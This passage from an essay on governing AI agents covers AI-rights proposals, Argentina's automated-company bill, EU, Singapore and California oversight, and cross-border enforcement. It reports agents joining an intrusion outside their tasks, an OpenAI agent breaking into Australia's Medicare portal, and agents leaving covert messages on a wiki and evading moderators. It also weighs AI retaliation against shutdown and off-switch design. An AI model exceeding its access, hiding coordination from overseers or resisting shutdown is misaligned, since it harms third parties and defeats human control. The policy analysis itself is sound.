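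The model also treats humans as a single player. As Salib and Goldstein point out, a developer that shuts down an AI keeps the benefits, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. A developer might therefore delete a system that other people would gain from trading with. This strengthens the case for rules that bind developers, but those rules could be safety requirements rather than rights for AIs.

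In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein compare the rights they propose for AI systems to those that companies and states already have. The comparison supports the narrow point that an entity does not need to be human to make contracts. It is weaker evidence about safety, because companies act through people who can refuse an order or go to prison.

### Duties without rights

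In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose giving AI agents legal duties without requiring that they have rights. Developers would design agents to refuse to break important laws, including core criminal prohibitions, even when a principal asks them to. One of their main worries is "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally commit crimes a human employee might refuse to commit.

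Under this approach, the law could recognise that an agent had violated a duty even though the agent could not own property or sue. The duty would give developers a standard to design for, which regulators could use to test agents. Governments could require proof that agents follow the law before allowing them to do sensitive work, especially work that uses the state's powers.

This proposal relies on how agents are designed rather than on fear of punishment, so Salib and Goldstein's objection to penalties does not defeat it. The two proposals differ mainly in what they expect developers to achieve. If developers can reliably make agents obey the law, people do not need to trade with them to keep the peace. But Salib and Goldstein are planning for systems whose goals developers tried and failed to control.

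Agents joined the July intrusion despite reasoning that it was outside their tasks. This is some evidence that current training falls short, but it does not show that better training would fail. Much emergent harm would also remain even if agents followed the law. For example, two pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement may be complying with competition law.

### What Argentina's bill would allow

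CNA reported that President Javier Milei, in a June 2026 *Financial Times* article, announced "non-human corporations" in which AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, an official gave the example of a news-writing algorithm that a newspaper could hire as a company, and described this company as a robot with no people in it.

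The Argentine government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) would replace the country's 1972 company law. Article 14 defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations. The company must declare this in its statutes, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay from its own assets for damage its agents cause. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same definition and liability rule from the bill that entered the Senate.

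The legal person is therefore the company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that a program like ChatGPT would not gain its own legal personality. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told CNA that some businesses, such as supermarkets without cashiers, already work this way.

Accounts differ on how much human involvement the bill requires. Lawyers told CNA that an automated company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, cited by iProfesional, concluded that the version sent to the Senate allowed boards made up of AI agents. Article 14 does not mention an administrator. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the senators would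 seek an amendment requiring humans to be responsible for these companies, which suggests that the original text was unclear.

There is similar confusion about ownership. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional. Article 1 of the draft requires at least one person to contribute to the company, but that person can be another company. Article 24 lets one single-member company own another, so there could be several companies between a company and its nearest human owner.

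The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as software on a blockchain and whose members can vote with digital tokens. According to Stanciuc, a DAO would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

None of this was law by 27 September 2026, when the bill was still in committee, according to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. The government had sent the bill to the Senate in May, and a committee held a first hearing in June that ended without a report, according to El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. La Nación's *Senado* describes a second meeting in August, after which the governing party still hoped to agree on a text with part of the opposition.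 A rival bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies but includes human responsibility in its title.

### Who would pay under the bill?

Article 18 of the draft limits members' losses to what they have agreed to contribute, and Article 30 lets them set the company's capital freely. If X had put its heating orchestrator into an automated company with $10,000 and no insurance, the neighbour could recover at most $10,000 of her $900,000 from that company. The company would also have little reason to prevent the accident, because the $20,000 of care in the earlier example would save it only $300 on average.

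Ordinary companies can be just as short of money, but they usually have employees whom a victim can sue or a prosecutor can charge, while an automated company may have none. Its customers could not easily check its finances either, because Article 7 makes each company's registry file public and free to read but excludes accounts and financial data.

The draft contains some safeguards. Article 3 lets a court look past the company to its members or controllers if someone uses the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, but courts must apply this exception narrowly. Article 17 provides for closing a company whose main and continuing business is criminal, which would not cover a single burst pipe.

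Pablo Serdán, a lawyer quoted by Pessarini, objects that it would be hard to prove malice or fault when the decisions came from algorithms, which have no will. Article 3 partly resolves this problem because it expressly requires no proof of intent to defraud or harm. A claimant would still have to show that someone had misused the company, and the company's lack of money and bad luck alone might not be enough to show that.

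Supporters stress certainty for investors. Maria Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer, told CNA that a dedicated category would give these businesses a more predictable framework, and that more than a dozen entrepreneurs had asked her about it. La Nación reported that the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit told senators the wider reform would make companies easier to trace. Opponents expect it to make them harder to trace. FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), a statement by civil-society groups, calls the company law a vehicle that "erases the trail". Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the companies inspectorate, told senators that the law's main purpose was to let business owners avoid all responsibility.

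### Kargieman's safeguards

Pessarini reports that the bill draws on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, the head of the satellite company Satellogic. His proposal included supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch, but the bill does not specify these safeguards. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI expert she interviewed, called the bill "a delirium" without these safeguards.

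Insurance is the most useful of these for a victim. A $1 million policy would cover the neighbour's whole loss even if the company had only $10,000, unless the policy excluded this kind of harm.

A committee whose members were jointly liable would put people with something to lose in charge of preventing harm. This works only if the members can see what the agents are doing and can stop them. Otherwise careful people might refuse to serve, and the company could recruit members who had no money to lose. The members might also buy their own insurance, which would protect victims but bring back moral hazard.

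A shutdown switch works only if someone notices the problem in time and the switch reaches every copy, including any running on other companies' computers. It also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal. They count shutdown as an attack, so in their model an AI that people could turn off at any moment would still have reason to strike first. A compromise might let a committee pause the agents in an emergency but require a court order to delete them, which would give the agents some protection while keeping them under human control.

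Other critics reject the idea altogether. Oscar Soria, co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, told Pessarini that legal personality for an autonomous AI would be irresponsible and dangerous. His objection is strongest against a system that owns itself. To extend it to an insured company with identifiable human owners, he would also have to explain why company law is not equally dangerous when an ordinary firm uses the same agents.

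### US states that bar AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for a range of things, including AI, land, bodies of water and plants.

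These laws would prevent a court from treating an agent as the owner of a bank account, but they do not clearly stop a company from letting agents make its decisions, because the company is the legal person. Utah bars AI personhood but has set up a framework for businesses to experiment with AI, according to CNA. Argentina's automated company might therefore be compatible with a ban like Utah's.

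In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US law might already let someone create a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then resign as its only member. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept a company with no members. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's directors or officers, and would keep people and companies responsible for harm the systems cause.

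Bans on AI personhood prevent a careless company from blaming an accident on an AI that has no money. But if nobody was careless, a ban does not settle whom the victim can sue. It would also rule out Salib and Goldstein's contracts, at least until legislators repealed it. That loss is small while people can still control AI systems, but it would grow if those systems became as capable as the ones in the model.

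### Can changing copies be one contracting party?

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent accept advance payment for a year of bookkeeping. Six months later, their operator has deleted 300 of them, retrained 400 and added 500 new ones. If the customer contracted with the original copies, it is unclear who still owes the work. A registered company that had signed the contract would still owe it, whichever copies did the work, just as an accounting firm does after staff leave.

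An AI collective could be a workable party to a contract if a register showed who may sign for it and its assets were separate from those of its operator and its individual copies. It would also need a rule for what happens if it splits, since one half might keep the money and leave the debts to the other. When a company divides under EU law, which raises a similar problem, the other successors can be jointly liable for a debt if the successor that took it over fails to pay.

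A company can remain the same legal person while the incentives of its AI copies change. Salib and Goldstein's argument works only if the AI that gives up an attack today benefits from trade later. If an operator retrains the copies to pursue different goals, the company's future profits may not serve their original goals. A promise not to retrain them would help, but it would also prevent people from correcting a dangerous system.

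Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but think it plausible that millions of coordinated copies with identical goals would act as one decision-maker. The agents on OpenAI's message board only partly fit that description. They coordinated on a large scale, but each had its own task, and about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the intrusion. If the main coordinator had signed a contract, it is hard to see what would have bound those 500 to it.

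The opposite problem arises when copies of one model run 100 automated companies with $10,000 each. The companies would be registered separately even if their agents always acted together, and someone harmed by one of them could claim only that company's $10,000. Article 25 of the Argentine draft treats companies as linked if the same people or companies control them. Copies of a model are not people or companies, so companies that shared only a model might not count as linked.

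Yonathan Arbel, Salib and Goldstein propose a partial solution in *How to Count AIs* (2026). Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation" and AIs would manage it. The managing AIs would have reason to share the corporation's resources only with systems that had the same goals, since others might spend them on something else. Each corporation would then tend to contain one reasonably unified decision-maker. This works only if the managers can recognise systems that share their goals, which developers still find difficult.

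## Public regulators and licensed private overseers

A company register can show who is responsible for a group of agents, but not whether several companies' agents are jointly filling every clinic's appointment book. Someone has to notice the pattern and have the power to stop it. A health regulator can inspect the clinics, but it usually has no authority over the companies whose agents made the reservations. A competition authority can compare prices across companies, but it does not oversee waiting times. AI laws cover more industries, though most deal with one model or one company at a time.

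### What the EU's code says about interaction

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A provider is the company that puts a model on the market, usually its developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes one way to comply.

Two of the code's lists mention interaction between AI systems. The list of model tendencies includes "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". Collusion, mis-coordination and conflict are the same three failures that Hammond et al. distinguish. The list of a model's circumstances includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems".

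The code treats these entries only as potential sources of risk. A provider must consider them when identifying the systemic risks its model poses, but need not analyse each one as a risk in itself. The only four risks that every signatory must analyse are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) credits the code with clarifying providers' obligations to mitigate multi-agent risks, which is more than its wording supports.

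Pricing agents show how much discretion this leaves providers. The code gives economic security as an example of what a model might endanger, so a provider could consider whether its model's tendency to collude creates a systemic risk. A systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market, be able to spread at scale, and be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Widespread collusion might meet the first two conditions. But GPT-4 kept prices high in an experiment published in 2024, so a provider could argue that the problem is not specific to the most advanced models and leave it out. An event like the July intrusion is harder to leave out, because cyberattacks and loss of control are both on the compulsory list.

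### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission calls the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice a voluntary tool, and Meta declined to sign it, but Meta must still meet its duties under the AI Act. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that the Commission's AI Office can enforce these duties from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025.

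Under the act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, test its model, order it to reduce a serious risk, and take the model off the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can use these powers to address interactions between agents through the models they run on. For example, it could place agents built on three developers' models in one simulated market and demand changes from each developer if prices stayed high. It could do much less about the burst pipe, because the fault lay in what the agents of X, Y and Z failed to tell one another, and if X, Y and Z rented their models, none of them would normally be a provider of a general-purpose model.

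Providers must also report serious incidents. The code asks them to keep records in advance, because the relevant information is often scattered and may be overwritten before anyone notices the harm. But a developer usually sees only its own model's part of a delegation chain, so even a careful report may cover only that part.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance for companies that use AI agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In May, after comments from more than 60 companies, IMDA published a revised version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which added a section on multi-agent risks.

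The new section is more concrete than the EU code. It describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks larger refunds. It warns of "agent sprawl", in which a company loses track of the agents it has created, and of pricing agents from different organisations that settle on higher prices. It also notes that testing becomes harder once agents cross company boundaries.

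Most of the advice concerns what a deployer can do with its own agents. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone and needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent. It does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. This is a sensible way to protect Dayos, but it would not reveal a pattern across five companies.

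| | Who has duties | Binding? | Who must look for harm between companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Providers, with extra duties for the most capable models | Yes | Each provider, as far as its own model creates a systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign | No, but following it helps to show compliance with the act | The same providers |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody, since it advises deployers | No | Nobody, although deployers should monitor their own agents |

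### Five areas for action, and a missing trigger

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop on this gap in Paris in 2026. The resulting memo, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, sets out five areas for action:

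- identify agents, through standard identifiers and registries of models
- evaluate how agents behave when they meet other agents, including hostile ones
- monitor them continuously, with automated containment that works at their speed
- report incidents before they grow into wider failures
- reward care, through liability, insurance and the terms on which large customers buy

The foundation's summary specifies neither a numerical threshold for triggering containment nor a body to order it. The Cooperative AI Foundation held a follow-up seminar in September, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), where a panel was asked who should do what.

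The July intrusion suggests that any departure from a system's declared design could serve as a trigger. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, so even one message between two of them was a sign that something had gone wrong. The message board appeared three days before the agents turned to Hugging Face, but a limit on total traffic might have missed it while few agents had joined. A rule based on the declared design would not require an estimate of normal traffic.

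Such a rule works only where someone has declared a design. In an open marketplace, agents belonging to strangers are supposed to communicate, so the operator has to measure consequences instead, such as how many reserved appointments go unused.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to get such measurements without having a government department invent them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

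Suppose the government allows at most two unauthorised payments in every 100,000. One private regulator might require a person to approve large sums, while another might connect its own software to each client's payment system. If both meet the limit, companies will tend to pick the cheaper or more convenient method. If one regulator's clients exceed it, the government can penalise that regulator without knowing how to write a better rule.

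Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators lack the expertise to turn public demands into technical requirements, and that a self-regulating industry is not accountable to the public. A private regulator can pay engineers competitive salaries and change its tests within days. Competition gives it a reason to find better tests, and unlike ordinary certification, the scheme is mandatory for companies.

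The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Say a private regulator earns $2 million a year and values each dollar due next year at 90 cents today. Its licence is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = $20 million. If overlooking clients' faults brings in $3 million of extra business, the regulator loses money on average only if its leniency creates more than a 15 per cent chance of losing the licence.

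In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a regulatory market and warned against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Because companies adjust to how closely regulators look, such payments leave regulators little reason to develop better methods. The researchers proposed rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward from any that miss something they should have found. Their result comes from a simplified game, and no government has yet tried the scheme on AI companies.

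When agents interact, the clients of different regulators may cause harm together, and the proposal does not fully solve this problem. If every booking agent reserves one slot too many, each regulator can truthfully report that its clients did nothing unusual. The government could set a limit for the whole market, say 5 per cent of reservations unused, and penalise all the regulators if the market exceeded it. But each regulator would then receive only part of the benefit of its own effort, much like the companies that shared the loss from the burst pipe. Counting each client's unused reservations would avoid this, but clinics would have to share their records.

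### California's auditors

California's SB 813 moved away from this idea as it was revised. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early version gave civil immunity for harm caused by models that a state-designated private body had certified. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe the protection more narrowly, as a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* explains that a later version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". Legislators removed the commission and both standards in August 2026. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the cuts but still called a state scheme premature.

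Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remainder on 9 September. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risks. It expressly does not require any company to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a company could cite a clean audit in its defence and still lose.

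The companion law imposes binding rules on auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must turn down work if a financial or business tie would impair their independence. The agency can remove offenders from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. It also reports that an 18 September order from Newsom moved several deadlines up to 2027. The order asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on placing auditors inside leading AI companies and on an off switch that the government could verify.

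California therefore has licensed overseers but lacks the other two main parts of a regulatory market: a required outcome and a duty to choose an overseer. However, SB 1119, signed a day later, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

A covered audit also examines the internal controls that one company needs to comply with state law, so two companies could both pass their audits even if their agents together harmed a third party.

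### Rating agencies and the 737 MAX

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said California could not expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Under SB 813, a company may still pay the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

Credit-rating agencies show why that condition may not be enough. Before 2008, banks that packaged home loans into securities could consult several agencies and hire the most generous, so an agency that was too strict risked losing future deals too. A US Senate inquiry reported in 2011 that over 90 per cent of the top ratings given to subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 had since fallen to junk status. Regulators could hardly close the agencies, because three firms issued nearly all ratings. In 2015 the SEC used a narrower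 penalty, suspending Standard & Poor's for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage security. A government could likewise suspend a private overseer of AI agents from one kind of work, which is a more believable threat than closing it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead arranged for auditors to be assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and for measurements to be repeated to check the auditors' work. They found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories cut their pollution.

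This is the best evidence available for changing who hires the auditor, but it has two limits here. Random assignment would remove the choice of regulator that drives competition in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. Also, if the first auditor was honest, a second measurement at a chimney should roughly match the first, but a second run of the same agents may still turn out differently.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on overseers who work for the company they oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let authorised Boeing employees approve much of the aircraft on its behalf. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after software called MCAS, acting on faulty readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. A House committee's 2020 report cited an internal survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied perceived potential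 undue pressure.

The 737 MAX also showed that danger can lie in how parts of a system affect one another, in this case the sensor, the software and the crew. Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not simulated this kind of sensor failure together with the cockpit alarms it would set off. Similarly, an auditor who checked X's, Y's and Z's controls separately would miss the burst pipe. Auditors placed inside AI companies, as Newsom's order contemplates, might see more than visiting auditors, but they would need an outside employer and regular rotation to withstand the pressure that Boeing's staff described.

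### A supervisor for the whole network

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments decided that supervising banks one at a time had missed risks that spread between them. The US created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings existing regulators together and can place a large non-bank company under stricter supervision. A research office attached to it can subpoena data from financial companies. The EU's equivalent, the European Systemic Risk Board, can only issue warnings and recommendations, but the authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not.

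A simple calculation shows what such a body could add for agents. Suppose each faulty agent causes *R* others to fail on average. If *R* is below 1, a single fault leads in total to

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

failures. With *R* = 0.9, the total is 10. But if half of the knock-on failures happen at other companies and each company counts only its own, all of them will measure *R* as 0.45 and expect fewer than two. If the true figure rose to 1.2, failures would keep multiplying while every company measured a reassuring 0.6.

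To estimate *R*, a supervisor would need to know which model and version each large group of agents runs on, which tools they share, and how much work passes between companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* suggests that agents must be visible and traceable, for example through agent identifiers, before anyone can govern them. In finance, governments backed a global identifier for companies only after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 and regulators struggled to work out who was exposed to which of its many subsidiaries.

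Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare the visibility they want for agents to the signals by which ships broadcast their identity and course. Those signals create a shared picture that no single owner controls. But ships that evade sanctions often switch their transmitters off, and an operator could turn off an agent's signals with less effort. An agent's messages also reveal far more about its principal than a ship's position reveals about its owner, so a supervisor should collect totals and samples rather than every exchange.

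One fair objection is that a network supervisor might use an untested model to restrict companies that have broken no rule. The US council faced this objection in court, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its decision to put the insurer MetLife under stricter supervision, partly because the council had not weighed the costs. A supervisor for agents could begin with the European board's weaker powers, publishing warnings and leaving a marketplace operator or a sector's own regulator to halt trading or change a rule. The drawback is that a fault may spread among agents before the supervisor can write a recommendation.

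### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the scheme in 1976. It removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

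A similar scheme for agents could combine reports that no single company would see together. One deployer might report that a partner's agent kept sending impossible schedules, while the partner reported that its schedules kept coming back unchanged. A neutral body that received both reports could see that nobody was checking the schedules passed between the two agents, before this caused an accident such as a burst pipe.

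Aviation's practice of protecting people who report suits AI companies less well than it suits pilots. A pilot who reports gains personal protection, but an engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose and may fear the employer more than the regulator. Protection against dismissal would probably matter more than a waived fine. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Confidentiality must cover only the report, and the underlying logs must stay available to courts. Otherwise, a company could report an accident to keep the evidence out of court.

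Investigations of serious harm should be compulsory. The NTSB can subpoena records after a crash, whereas METR examined the July intrusion at OpenAI's invitation.

| | Data it would need | Who can compel that data today |
|---|---|---|
| Network supervisor | Models and versions in use, shared tools, and volumes of work between companies | No single authority, though a sector's regulator can demand some of it from companies it supervises |
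| Confidential reporting scheme | Accounts of near misses, including the messages on both sides of a hand-off | Nobody, because reports are voluntary |
| Accident investigator | Full logs from every company in the chain | Courts in a lawsuit, and the European Commission from model providers |

### People outside the contracts

A patient may be unable to get an appointment because agents have reserved them all. She has no contract with any agent's owner and may not know that agents are the cause. Overseers paid by companies will tend to focus on the companies' concerns unless the law gives people like her a way to take part in oversight.

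California's new laws offer very little to someone whose problem is an AI agent. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency consults consumer, labour and civil-society groups only "as appropriate". AB 1405 lets members of the public report misconduct by an auditor, not by an agent. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but every company involved may have complied with the Act.

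The "super-complaint" in British law suits this situation better. It lets approved consumer groups complain about any feature of a market that significantly harms consumers, without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the authority must respond within 90 days. In 2018, Citizens Advice complained that loyal customers were paying more than new ones for insurance and other services. Regulators later banned the practice for home and motor insurance, with effect from January 2022. A group could complain about vanishing appointments in the same way, but patients might also have to wait three years for a remedy.

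People also need a say in the outcomes that overseers must achieve. Expertise in AI does not settle whether 5 per cent of appointments may go unused, because that is a question about convenience and fairness. Ordinary public consultations are easy to flood. After the US communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, New York's Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, and agents can now write such comments at almost no cost. A panel of randomly chosen citizens, paid to hear evidence, resists flooding because nobody can gain a seat by sending more messages.

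Such a panel would decide how much waiting is tolerable, and engineers would work out how to stay within that limit. The panel would therefore not need to judge a cascade of software failures, which critics would say it cannot do. The panel's view would influence decisions only if the regulator had to publish its reasons for departing from it.

Providing a remedy is harder than providing a hearing. Most patients lose too little to justify a lawsuit, so the most useful order would require the booking system to release unconfirmed slots. That would help later patients, but not one whose illness worsened during the delay. She would need compensation, perhaps from a fund like those for oil spills, and she would have to show that agents had taken the appointments to claim it. Clinics would therefore have to record which bookings came from agents, and only a regulator or a legislature could make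 all of them do so.

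## International law and agents that act across borders

A national regulator could order every clinic to record which bookings agents made, but it would struggle to get records from an agent's owner in another country. Australia faced this problem in 2026, when an agent owned by the American company OpenAI opened non-public files on an Australian government website.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. At about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in California, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.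 It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It also read parts of internal program files and saved a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach in a review of past activity. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

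OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, which had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

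Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government promised on 10 November to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from an official review but has not released the full review. A parliamentary committee then published another 46 recommendations. None of these has changed the law yet, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

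### Whose law applied

Both countries' laws could apply. A state may generally apply its criminal law to conduct abroad that has effects on its own territory. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which a French steamer struck a Turkish one on the high seas and killed eight people. The Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute the French officer on watch because the effects had occurred on a Turkish ship. Later treaties reversed this result for collisions at sea, but states still claim jurisdiction over other crimes based on their effects.

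Australia's Criminal Code follows the same approach. It covers computer offences whose results occur in Australia, although the Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution of a foreign company that acted entirely abroad. Proving the offence would be harder than establishing jurisdiction. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company did. The code lets a court attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but a prosecutor would need internal evidence of that culture.

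Officials have suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. A court would consider whether the developer had taken reasonable steps, rather than what it had intended. This test would suit cases involving agents better, because a developer's precautions leave more evidence than its state of mind.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that someone could argue that a company is reckless if it tests a hacking agent with the agent's safeguards disabled, but no court has applied the statute to advanced AI models. The offence fits the Medicare agent's case poorly, because the agent's task was research, and reading files may not count as damage.

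No criminal case has followed in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also claims that the agent broke no current law, but no court has decided that. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked him about it.

Civil law is more promising. The law firm Mallesons advises that organisations in Australia will often be liable for what their agents do. The location of the damage also usually determines which law applies. If X, Y and Z in the burst-pipe example were based in three different countries, an Australian or EU court would generally apply the law of the country where the flat was flooded.

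### Compelling evidence and collecting a judgment

In late September, The News International's *Australia summons OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs after rogue AI agent breach* (2026) reported that an Australian Senate inquiry had "formally summoned" the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. An Australian committee cannot in practice force someone in California to attend. The documents tabled in November came from the Australian government, and OpenAI still held the agent's logs.

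Australian police could ask the US Justice Department to obtain those logs through a mutual assistance treaty, which can take months. Since 2024, another agreement has let Australian authorities send orders directly to US service providers, which is faster. But it covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the Australian offence Hattie mentions has a maximum of two. The agreement was also designed for obtaining customers' communications rather than records of a company's own experiments.

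US authorities could subpoena the logs much more easily, though the harm occurred in Australia. No authority can request evidence about an incident it doesn't know about. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a German wiki, to leave messages for one another (Fortune, 2026). When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, but OpenAI apparently told no one at the time. It later acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

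If Australia sued OpenAI for the cost of securing the portal and won, no treaty would require US courts to enforce the judgment. California's courts enforce many foreign awards of compensation under a state statute, if the foreign court had jurisdiction and gave the defendant a fair hearing. The statute excludes fines and other penalties, so Australia's planned regulator could not use it to collect a penalty from a company in California.

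To enforce the fine, the regulator would have to rely on the company's business interests in Australia. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, as The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* notes, and Australians buy its services. A small developer with no customers or property in the country could ignore the fine.

### Did the United States owe Australia anything?

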